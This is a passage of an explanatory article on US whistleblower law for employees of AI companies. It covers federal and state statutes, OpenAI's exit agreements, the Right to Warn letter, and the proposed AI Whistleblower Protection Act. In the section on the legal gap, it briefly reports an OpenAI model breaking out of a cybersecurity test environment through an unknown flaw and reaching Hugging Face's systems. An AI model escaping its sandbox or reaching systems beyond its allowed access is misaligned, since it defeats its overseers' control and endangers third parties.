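# Legal protection for employees who report concealed wrongdoing or danger at technology companies

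## How whistleblower protection works and where it leaves technology employees

Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports it to someone able to act on it, whether a manager, a regulator or the public. Retaliation is harm an employer does in response, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or a lawsuit. In the United States, protection comes from dozens of federal and state statutes rather than a single law. Many followed a scandal in one industry, and they differ greatly in whom they protect and which reports they cover.

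Technology companies strain this arrangement because outsiders can see little of how their products work. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2019) argued that property rights in algorithms block public scrutiny of them, and proposed whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements by revealing that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group that advised California's governor, listed whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations among the key instruments for transparency at AI companies.

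### An exception to at-will employment

Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, meaning that either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none. Only Montana departs from this default, requiring good cause for dismissal after a probation period. Elsewhere, an employer that fires an engineer for writing an unwelcome memo has broken no law unless an exception applies. Union contracts and discrimination statutes limit the rule, and courts in most states allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates clear public policy, though the scope of that doctrine varies by state.

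A whistleblower statute is another exception to at-will employment. It bars a company from dismissing an engineer for making a protected report, but the company can still dismiss her for poor work, to save money, or because a new manager dislikes her. Many retaliation cases therefore become disputes about the employer's motive.

### The seven parts of a statute

Anti-retaliation statutes vary in length and drafting, but nearly all of them settle the same seven matters:

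1. who is covered;
2. what the worker may report;
3. to whom;
4. on what belief;
5. what counts as retaliation;
6. who must prove what;
7. what the worker can win.

A report that meets the conditions on content, recipient and belief is a "protected disclosure". A worker who fails any one of the seven conditions can lose the whole claim, however serious the matter she reported.

Whether a whistleblower law applies depends on both the employer and the worker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main federal statute on corporate fraud, applies to companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, along with their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which prohibits retaliation by employers, applies to anyone who employs at least one person. It also counts former employees and individual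 independent contractors as employees, so it could cover a freelance tester of AI models.

Some whistleblower laws protect only reports of certain listed offences, some protect reports of any breach of law, and some go further. Of the state and federal laws compared here, New York's has the widest test. It protects reports of breaches of law and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that federal law on government employees also uses. The danger must be serious and identifiable, but it need not be illegal.

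Statutes also specify to whom a worker can safely report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or other person at the company with authority to investigate, but not reports to the press.

The law usually requires a worker to have a "reasonable belief" in what she reports. She can be wrong and keep her protection, provided that a person with the same knowledge could have believed the report. New York's old section 740 was stricter and required proof of an actual violation of law that also endangered the public. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of a worker's claim under that section. The old section did not protect workers who made an honest and reasonable mistake, or who correctly reported a violation that endangered nobody. The current text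 protects a worker who reasonably believes that there is either a violation or a danger to the public. The New York State Department of Labor's notice to employees dates that version to January 26, 2022.

Whistleblower statutes treat discharge and demotion as retaliation, and most also cover threats, harassment and other discrimination at work. New York's law also covers acts that would damage a former employee's job prospects, as well as threats to report a worker or a worker's relative to the immigration authorities. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, prohibits an employer from retaliating against someone it merely suspects has disclosed information or may do so. It also forbids company policies that prevent protected reports.

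Many claims would fail if workers had to carry the whole burden of proof, since employers rarely write down that they fired someone for a report. Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden using a rule taken from an aviation safety statute. The worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. California has a similar two-step rule in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that this rule governs claims under section 1102.5. New York's section 740 has no such clause, but it gives the employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the worker's protected conduct.

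The main federal remedies for a worker who wins are reinstatement and back pay, plus legal costs. New York adds punitive damages if the employer acted willfully, maliciously or wantonly, but a court there can also order a worker whose suit had no basis in law or fact to pay the employer's legal fees. California provides a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the worker, but that is small compared with a senior AI engineer's pay, so the ordinary damages matter more.

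Filing deadlines and forced arbitration can defeat these protections. A worker has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Department of Labor, one year to complain to the California Labor Commissioner, and two years to sue under New York's section 740. Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such terms for claims made under it. California passed a broader law that bars employers from requiring workers to waive any legal forum as a condition of employment, but an injunction prevents the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against arbitration agreements that fall under the Federal Arbitration Act.

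### The American patchwork

For private-sector workers, federal protection generally depends on the subject of the report. The Taxpayer First Act, for instance, forbids any employer, publicly traded or not, to punish a worker for reporting underpaid tax. Federal law therefore protects an employee of a privately held AI company who reports that it cheats on its taxes, but an employee who reports that its product is dangerous is protected only if some other statute applies.

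The two best-known laws that might apply both concern investors. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and its whistleblower section is more generous in several ways. A worker can go straight to federal court, usually has up to six years to do so, and recovers double back pay. The section forbids retaliation by any "employer", whether or not the company's shares trade publicly. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, though, it does not ban forced arbitration.

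Dodd-Frank also has a trap, which the Supreme Court made clear in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers was a vice president of Digital Realty, a real estate company, from 2010 to 2014. He reported possible securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, he had not reported to the SEC and did not use the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure in time, which left him with only a Dodd-Frank claim. Two lower courts let that claim go ahead.

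The dispute concerned two passages of the same section. One defines a "whistleblower" as someone who provides information about a securities violation to the SEC. The other protects whistleblowers who make disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include internal reports. Somers argued that the second passage would mean little if it excluded internal reporters. The Court ruled against him unanimously. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), an analysis for Congress, explains the reasoning: courts must follow a statute's definition of a term, and the purpose of this definition was to get people to tell the SEC. The second passage still protects a worker who reports both internally and to the SEC, and whose employer punishes her for the internal report. Reporting both ways is common, since about 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower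 awards in 2016 had first raised the matter inside their companies.

That figure also supports the opposite conclusion. If most people start with a manager, most go through a period when Dodd-Frank does not protect them, and an employer that reacts quickly can fire them during it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow reading, arguing that a wide one would bring more costly lawsuits and bypass internal and administrative procedures. But Vanatko also noted commentators' worry that the ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to skip the internal report and go directly to the government.

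New York, by contrast, requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. Section 740 waives this duty in several situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or when the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Someone in New York who suspects securities fraud is thus required by state law to start inside the company, while a federal statute protects her only once she has reported outside it. She can satisfy both statutes by reporting internally and externally at about the same time, but few people would guess that without a lawyer.

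The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 has the broad danger standard that employees of AI companies would want, but it covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A federal scientist who warns of a lawful but serious hazard has a protection that a scientist at an AI company lacks, even if both have studied the same model.

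California law matters most in practice because so many AI companies have their offices there. Section 1102.5 applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers breaches of any federal or state statute or any federal, state or local regulation. It is a strong law for reports of such breaches, but it covers only breaches. It also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. Test results, model designs and security weaknesses could all plausibly be trade secrets, so a company could at least argue that it punished an employee for disclosing them rather than for reporting a breach.

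### When an AI company goes public

Several large AI developers have recently gone public, which brings them under Sarbanes-Oxley, or have taken steps toward doing so. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that month that it had also filed confidentially, but left the timing of any offering open, according to Barmann's *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* (2026).

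Sarbanes-Oxley applies once a company has a class of securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, as an exchange listing requires, or has to file reports under section 15(d), a duty that starts when a registration statement for a public offering takes effect. A confidential draft alone meets neither condition, so the act's protection for Anthropic employees who report investor fraud internally most likely dates from the November listing, not the June submission. The act also covers subsidiaries included in a parent company's consolidated accounts, so employees of Google DeepMind, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet, have had this protection all along.

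Going public changes which laws apply to a company, and it also makes an engineer's knowledge of a product's failings more likely to contradict something the company has told investors. A public company must regularly report on its business, risks and finances, and any of those statements can be false. A private company makes fewer such statements, mostly to a small group of investors.

Dodd-Frank's protection depends less on whether a company is publicly listed. Federal rules against securities fraud also apply to private share sales, so an employee of an unlisted company can already claim that protection if she tells the SEC that the company lied to investors in a funding round. Listing adds protection for an employee who tells only her manager.

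Under either act, a report is protected only if it concerns a listed kind of violation, so reporting a danger to the public is not protected in itself.

### One engineer, five laws

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company tests whether a new model will help an intruder break into a hospital's computer network, and finds that it does. Her managers record that the model passed and release it on schedule. She objects, and the company fires her.

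Suppose first that the company is private, that no statute required the test or the publication of its result, and that the company had told investors and customers nothing about it. She told only her manager. Sarbanes-Oxley does not bind the company. Dodd-Frank does not protect her, since she reported no securities violation and did not go to the SEC. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. If she works in California, section 1102.5 does not protect her because she had no breach of law to report. If she works in New York, section 740 protects her, provided that she reasonably believed the model posed a substantial and specific danger. A model that helps intruders get into hospital networks seems a plausible example, though her employer would surely dispute that the danger was "specific" if she could name neither a hospital nor a likely attacker.

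Suppose the company has told its investors that every model passes its security tests before release. The same test log could then be evidence of possible securities fraud, and her protection would depend on whether the company is publicly listed and whom she told. The table shows the results under the four laws that could apply to her. It assumes that her belief is reasonable and, for each state law, that she works in that state.

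| Her situation | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | California 1102.5 | New York 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, no law broken, told her manager | No | No | No | Yes |
| Listed company, no law broken, told her manager | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private company, investors misled, told her manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private company, investors misled, told the SEC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she told a supervisor first or had an excuse |
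| Listed company, investors misled, told her manager | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listed company, investors misled, told the SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she told a supervisor first or had an excuse |
| Any company, told only a journalist | No | No | No | No |

She would have a good excuse in New York, because the managers who hid the result already knew about it and had shown they would not correct it.

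As the second row shows, a stock market listing helps her only if the concealment also deceived investors or broke another rule on the Sarbanes-Oxley list. Wire fraud is on that list, and the statutory text does not limit it to fraud against shareholders, so a false assurance used to win a paying customer might also qualify. If the company said nothing about its tests, she may have no false statement to point to.

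An engineer's choice of words could matter as much as the facts she reports. A memo stating "this model is dangerous and we should not have shipped it" is about safety, but it is also about fraud if she adds that the company has told investors the opposite. Engineers are trained to write about safety and have no particular reason to know what the finance department has put in a filing.

She would also be better protected if the company had broken other laws. If a regulation had required it to report the failed test to a state agency, California's section 1102.5 would protect her whether she complained to her manager or to the agency, subject to the argument over trade secrets. A separate statute for contractors' employees, 41 U.S.C. 4712, might cover a warning of public danger if the work happened to fall under a federal contract.

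The last row is the bleakest, and it applies even when the company has plainly broken the law. Section 232.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who disclose information about their working conditions, and the California Labor Commissioner's summary does not specify who must receive the information. But a model's behaviour toward a hospital network is hard to describe as a working condition of the person who tested it.

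### The gap

The engineer has the least protection when the danger is real and her company has lawfully hidden it. If the company is private and outside New York, none of the five laws protects her, and a stock market listing alone would not change that. The gap is wide because AI is new. Legislatures write safety rules for hazards they already know about, so workers at the front of the field tend to see dangers before any rule covers them. Sayidali and colleagues note that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, saying that ordinary whistleblower law covered violations but the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

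A newer California law, SB 53, protects some warnings about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but only warnings about catastrophic risks. A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers nationwide.

The invented engineer's case resembles a recent incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

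## The case for protecting warnings about lawful dangers

The broad view of whistleblower protection is that the law should protect a technology worker who warns of a serious danger, whether or not her employer has broken any rule. Thirteen industry insiders demanded this protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. The main supporters of this view in Congress are Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supports their bill, as does Karl Koch, a co-author of Sayidali's who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative to help insiders at AI companies.

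They give several different reasons, and the differences matter, because each reason supports a somewhat different law.

### What the company knows

The main argument is that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Senator Chris Coons raises this concern in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by his office. The Right to Warn letter said more specifically that AI companies hold private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are, and that they have only weak duties to share any of it with governments.

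Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI company is usually the first to learn that its model is dangerous, because it trains the model and runs the early tests.
2. Outsiders cannot check, since they see neither the tests nor the decisions that follow from them.
3. Disclosure can cost the company a launch, a customer or an investor, so it has a reason to keep quiet.
4. The law does not force it to speak, because safety rules lag behind the technology.
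5. That leaves the employees who saw the problem.
6. Most of them will stay silent if speaking up would ruin them.

The fourth step, which separates the broad view from ordinary whistleblower law, is that safety rules lag behind the technology, so protecting only people who report violations is not enough. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, made this point in a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley's office published. They wrote that past disclosures in Silicon Valley had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Their examples were engineers who exposed AI models released without proper safeguards, and former staff who disclosed data on harm to young people. Because these people all spoke without the new law, their cases are good evidence that insiders know about such dangers, but weaker evidence that insiders need more protection before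 they will talk. The groups would answer that nobody can count the people who kept quiet.

The second and third steps are truer of some dangers than others. Anyone can question a released chatbot, and outside researchers find many faults that way. They cannot see a failed test on an unreleased model, a decision to skip a test, or a model that the company uses only internally. Companies also have some reason to disclose faults, if only because a customer who discovers one may sue. So the argument is strongest for unreleased systems, internal decisions and poor security, and weakest for defects that users will run into anyway. Studies of who detects corporate wrongdoing can test the fifth step, that employees are the source that remains.

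The sixth step is about fear, and for that the broad view's supporters have one very good example.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids workers to share a company's confidential information, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it uses only public facts. This one also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned.

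Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million.

The company backed down within days of the first report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported on company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

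As far as anyone has shown, nobody lost money, but the threat was still harmful because it could silence the people who signed. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with ending the practice and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

A second dispute bore more directly on whistleblowing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made employees waive their right to government rewards for informants and had required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. Grassley wrote to Altman about the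 agreements that year, and his office still called the illegal terms "alleged" in a later press release.

The equity threat is well documented, but the terms it enforced restricted criticism in general, and they don't show that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger. The complaint to the SEC described something worse, an attempt to interfere with employees' communication with the government, but there is less public evidence for it.

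The Right to Warn letter came out in June 2024, between the two. Kokotajlo signed it. It asked AI companies, rather than legislators, for four commitments:

- to stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risk;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
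- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last of these is less radical than it sounds because it was conditional. The signatories claimed the freedom to go public only until a company had an adequate anonymous process, and they accepted that employees should then use that process first.

Employees have reasons for fear besides their contracts. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern, but the known facts don't establish that, because the timing fits either account. They make a sounder, narrower point that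 almost no one outside can tell whether the firing was retaliation, and that colleagues deciding whether to speak up have to make the same guess.

### Four reasons to protect a warning

Protecting insiders who report dangers helps the authorities to detect those dangers and deters companies from creating them. The strength of this argument depends on how often warnings are true and how much harm they avert. Suppose that investigating a warning costs *c*, that acting on a true warning averts harm worth *H*, and that a share *p* of warnings are true. Ignoring everything else, protection is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If the averted harm is worth a hundred times the cost of an investigation, protection is worthwhile even when slightly fewer than one warning in a hundred is true. That is why supporters of the broad view emphasize severe harms. This calculation leaves out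 the harm from leaked secrets, and it assumes that someone competent receives the warning and can act on it. A regulator with no power over a lawful product may be able to do very little.

People who bear a risk may also have a claim to know about it, regardless of what officials can do. A hospital might want to disconnect some equipment if it knew that a new AI model could break into its network. This reason supports wider disclosure than the first one. It favors telling the public, or at least the people in danger, while detection and deterrence require only a channel to the authorities.

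In *Business Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1982, the philosopher Richard De George argued that this interest makes it morally permissible for an employee to go outside the company if three conditions are met. The company's product or policy must threaten serious harm to the public. The employee must have reported the threat to her immediate superior. If that achieved nothing, she must have exhausted the other internal routes, up to the board if possible. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and that the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

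De George's five conditions, written with engineers and unsafe products in mind, require serious harm but don't require the company to have broken the law. He supports the broad view on that point, but he is stricter than most of its supporters about going to management first, and closer to New York's section 740 than to the Senate bill. His last condition also means that a protection statute turns some permissions to speak up into duties, because more employees will find the risk worth taking if the law makes speaking up less dangerous.

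The engineer from the hospital example has told her managers, and her test log should meet the demand for evidence. If she has not also tried the board, De George would probably tell her to do so before going public. He would not consider her obliged to go public unless she expected it to work.

A third reason is the worker's own freedom of conscience and speech. In an interview published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley called the companies' secrecy terms "a violation of free speech". That is doubtful as constitutional law, because the First Amendment restrains governments and OpenAI is a private company, but it is a strong moral complaint. Kokotajlo's case illustrates it most clearly. He would have had to give up criticizing OpenAI for the rest of his life to keep pay he had already earned.

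However, free speech is an awkward basis for a whistleblower statute. It covers complaints about office food as well as warnings about weapons, and it covers sincere people whose beliefs are unreasonable, so it cannot explain why the law should require a serious danger or a reasonable belief. Grassley himself does not take the principle very far. He said in the same interview that his bill was not about upending non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' right to confidentiality.

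The fourth reason is complicity. The best-known account of it is Michael Davis's *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Davis, also a philosopher, thought that De George's theory did not fit real whistleblowers. In that theory, they are bystanders who can prevent harm to others without suffering too much themselves, but real whistleblowers often suffer badly and seldom prevent anything. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger and who testified about that decision after the shuttle was lost in 1986. His testimony could not save the crew, but Davis held that he had to give it because silence would have made him part of a cover-up.

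Davis replaced preventing harm with avoiding complicity as the basis for the duty to speak out. On this view, an employee must reveal what she learned through her voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

Davis's theory fits safety staff at AI companies rather well. A tester's job is to make a model trustworthy, and if her managers ignore her result but describe the model as tested when they release it, they are using her work to reassure people. Resigning does not undo that. But the theory does not support all the protection that the broad view calls for, because it requires wrongdoing, and a lawful danger need not involve any. A company might know about a risk, weigh it honestly and release the model in the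 belief that the benefits are greater. An employee who disagrees with that judgement has found a danger, and perhaps a mistake, but she is not obviously an accomplice to wrongdoing. The theory also assigns the duty to speak only to people who turn out to be right, which nobody can know beforehand. The law's reasonable-belief test can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, although Davis was describing when a person must speak, and the law decides only whether an employer may punish her for speaking.

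Unlike the other reasons, complicity supports protecting the tester even when her warning comes too late to help. If she really has a duty to speak, it seems unfair to let her employer ruin her for doing it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a few pages long, and much of its wording follows Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. Senator Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with the backing of three Republican and three Democratic senators, including himself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

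The bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, regardless of size or revenue. The employer need not be an AI developer, so a hospital that uses an AI system to sort patients would also be bound. The 2025 text already includes independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the later defence bill amendment with extending protection to contractors.

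A worker may report two kinds of matter. The first is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or above the state of the art. One example is poor protection of a leading model's files. A worker who reports a vulnerability does not have to show that the danger is substantial.

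The definitions have some odd limits. A breach of state law, including California's SB 53, counts as an AI violation only if it also involves a breach of federal law or a danger. The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. Companies now put AI models into many of their products, so an employer might try to apply that exclusion too broadly.

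A worker can report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, and she does not have to tell the company first. She can also report to her supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. These internal reports have their own protection, which avoids the problem in *Digital Realty*. The list of recipients does not include journalists, outside researchers or the public.

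**On what belief.** The usual reasonable-belief test applies.

The bill forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a whistleblower, or to discriminate against her in other ways, including in the terms of "post-employment". A threat to cancel a former employee's equity because she had written to Congress would very probably qualify as retaliation. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and companies could argue that handing over trade secrets is unlawful. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets to the government in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A warning about a lawful danger does not obviously fit, and the bill does not extend the immunity.

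To enforce the bill's protection, an employee must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill takes its procedure and its contributing-factor test from the aviation statute that Sarbanes-Oxley also draws on. If the Secretary has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the delay is not due to the employee's bad faith, the employee can sue in federal district court and ask for a jury.

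If S. 1792 is read literally, an engineer who waits four months after the retaliation to see a lawyer may already have lost a claim that appears to last for years. The bill sets limits for lawsuits of six years from the retaliation and three years from the discovery of the key facts, with an outer limit of ten. But she can sue only after filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and the procedure the bill borrows from aviation law gives her just 90 days to do that. Sarbanes-Oxley replaces the 90 days with a longer period. S. 1792 does not, but adding a sentence to the bill could fix this.

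An employee who wins her case can receive reinstatement with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation that includes legal costs, and any other relief that the Secretary or the court thinks appropriate. That other relief matters at AI companies, where equity may be worth more than salary and may not count as back pay.

No contract, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights, and no agreement can require an employee to arbitrate before she seeks relief.

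The bill would give the engineer at a private company outside New York a federal claim, which she doesn't have today. Her managers recorded a failed test as a pass, which looks very much like a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, and she told someone who had authority over her. If she had told only a journalist, she would still have no claim.

The bill would have done less for Kokotajlo. OpenAI put his equity at risk because he would not sign a contract, and the bill forbids retaliation for giving information to particular recipients, not for refusing to sign. Had he signed, the bar on waivers would have preserved his right to warn a regulator or a senator, but his promise not to criticise OpenAI in public would have stood. Because Grassley chose to leave confidentiality agreements in force, the bill largely fails to address the episode its supporters cite most often. The case for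 the bill therefore rests mainly on detection and deterrence, and not on the signatories' claim to speak to the public, which the bill does not protect.

### The defence bill amendment

The Senate referred S. 1792 to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced, and a copy of wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page, stored in June 2026, listed no later action. The twenty-two groups addressed their letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

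Grassley and Coons therefore tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence authorisation act. Members attach unrelated proposals to this act because it is so likely to become law. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists their amendment, SA 6115, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the bill. It was one of more than 500 amendments listed that day, and like the others it carries the note "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, that means the amendment was available for a later vote, not that senators rejected it.

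How Congress assembled the final bill did not favour the amendment. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on the bill it had reported on June 16 and the one the House had passed on July 22. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the Senate committee had finished its version, so it could have reached the final text only through the House's version or as an addition by the negotiators. The negotiators did include matters far from defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a water resources act, a forestry act and a division called "Other Matters". Neither the committee's announcement nor the bill's list of divisions mentions AI whistleblowers, but a short provision could still be inside one of the divisions, so whether the amendment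 survived is unconfirmed.

A third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues think the Grassley bill is the strongest of the proposals. They praise its reasonable-belief standard, its protection for both internal and external reports, and its ban on arbitration clauses. But they find three significant gaps across the proposals, and argue that Congress could close each with tools it already uses in other whistleblower laws.

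In their history of financial law, they write that it took SEC rules made after Dodd-Frank to go after the tactics companies used to buy silence. The Senate bill has no equivalent. It makes waivers unenforceable, but it does not forbid companies to put intimidating clauses in contracts, and it gives no agency the power to fine those that do. An engineer who reads such a clause without a lawyer may well believe it is enforceable. The bill also has no rule to keep informants' names secret and offers them no reward.

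### Is "danger" too vague?

The most common objection to the broad view is that "danger" has no clear definition. A court can check a report of lawbreaking against the text of the law, but it has no comparable standard for danger, since almost any powerful technology is dangerous to someone. A company that has to guess which complaints are legally protected may become unwilling to discipline or fire any disgruntled employee.

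Supporters reply that "substantial and specific danger" has a long record. Congress adopted the phrase for federal employees in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Senate committee's report on that law explained that the phrase would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment.

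The courts have since clarified the test, most usefully in the case of Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears such cases identified three things to consider: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how serious it would be. After a second appeal, the board that decides federal employment disputes ordered her reinstatement in 2011. Her warning involved no catastrophe, which supports the claim by Sayidali and colleagues that the courts have not required one. They contrast this with SB 53, which protects safety warnings only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

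But in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court refused to protect a prison psychologist's warning that a prison camp lacked suicide-watch arrangements, because it thought the danger too speculative.

The record shows that "danger" does have limits, contrary to the objection, and that courts apply them against workers. It also creates a difficulty for the broad view that its supporters seldom discuss. Many people who signed the Right to Warn letter were worried about AI systems that do not yet exist, and about a loss of human control at some unknown date. Such harm could be enormous, but it is uncertain and perhaps distant, so a warning about it would be weak on two of the three considerations in *Chambers*. The engineer with a test log would probably pass, but a colleague whose memo called the company's whole research programme reckless would look more like the employee who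 thought the agency was doing too little for the environment.

The AI industry also has few standards as settled as those nuclear engineers use to judge whether a cooling system is adequate. A company's own written policy might supply a standard. If the company has promised not to release a model with a certain ability until certain safeguards are in place, an employee can give a specific warning by pointing to the ability and the missing safeguard. Relying on company policies helps workers most at companies that have made precise promises, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

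The Senate bill also adds words that were not at issue in the federal employment cases. A federal employee has to disclose a danger, while a worker under S. 1792 has to report a *failure to appropriately respond* to one. An engineer who writes to her manager the day after finding a hazard may be doing so before the company has failed to respond. If the company fires her the next day, it could argue that her memo fell outside the definition. A court might well reject that argument, since firing the person who found the problem is a poor way to respond to it. But the forty-odd years of practice that supporters rely on concern "substantial and specific danger", not what counts as an appropriate response.

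## The case for limiting protection to defined harms and set channels

Some legislators and advocates would protect more than reports of lawbreaking, but think "danger" alone is too loose a test. They want a statute to protect reports of lawbreaking, or of serious harms that the statute defines, when the worker takes them to someone who can judge them and keep the company's secrets. California adopted this view in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

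### Reasons for a narrower law

If a company knows which complaints the law protects, it can keep managing other employees as usual. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument in a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) excerpted in its analysis of SB 53. They wrote that the law needs a "brightline threshold" because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They preferred existing law, which ties protection to illegal acts, and found even SB 53's wording too subjective. The middle view sets the threshold at a number of casualties or a sum of money.

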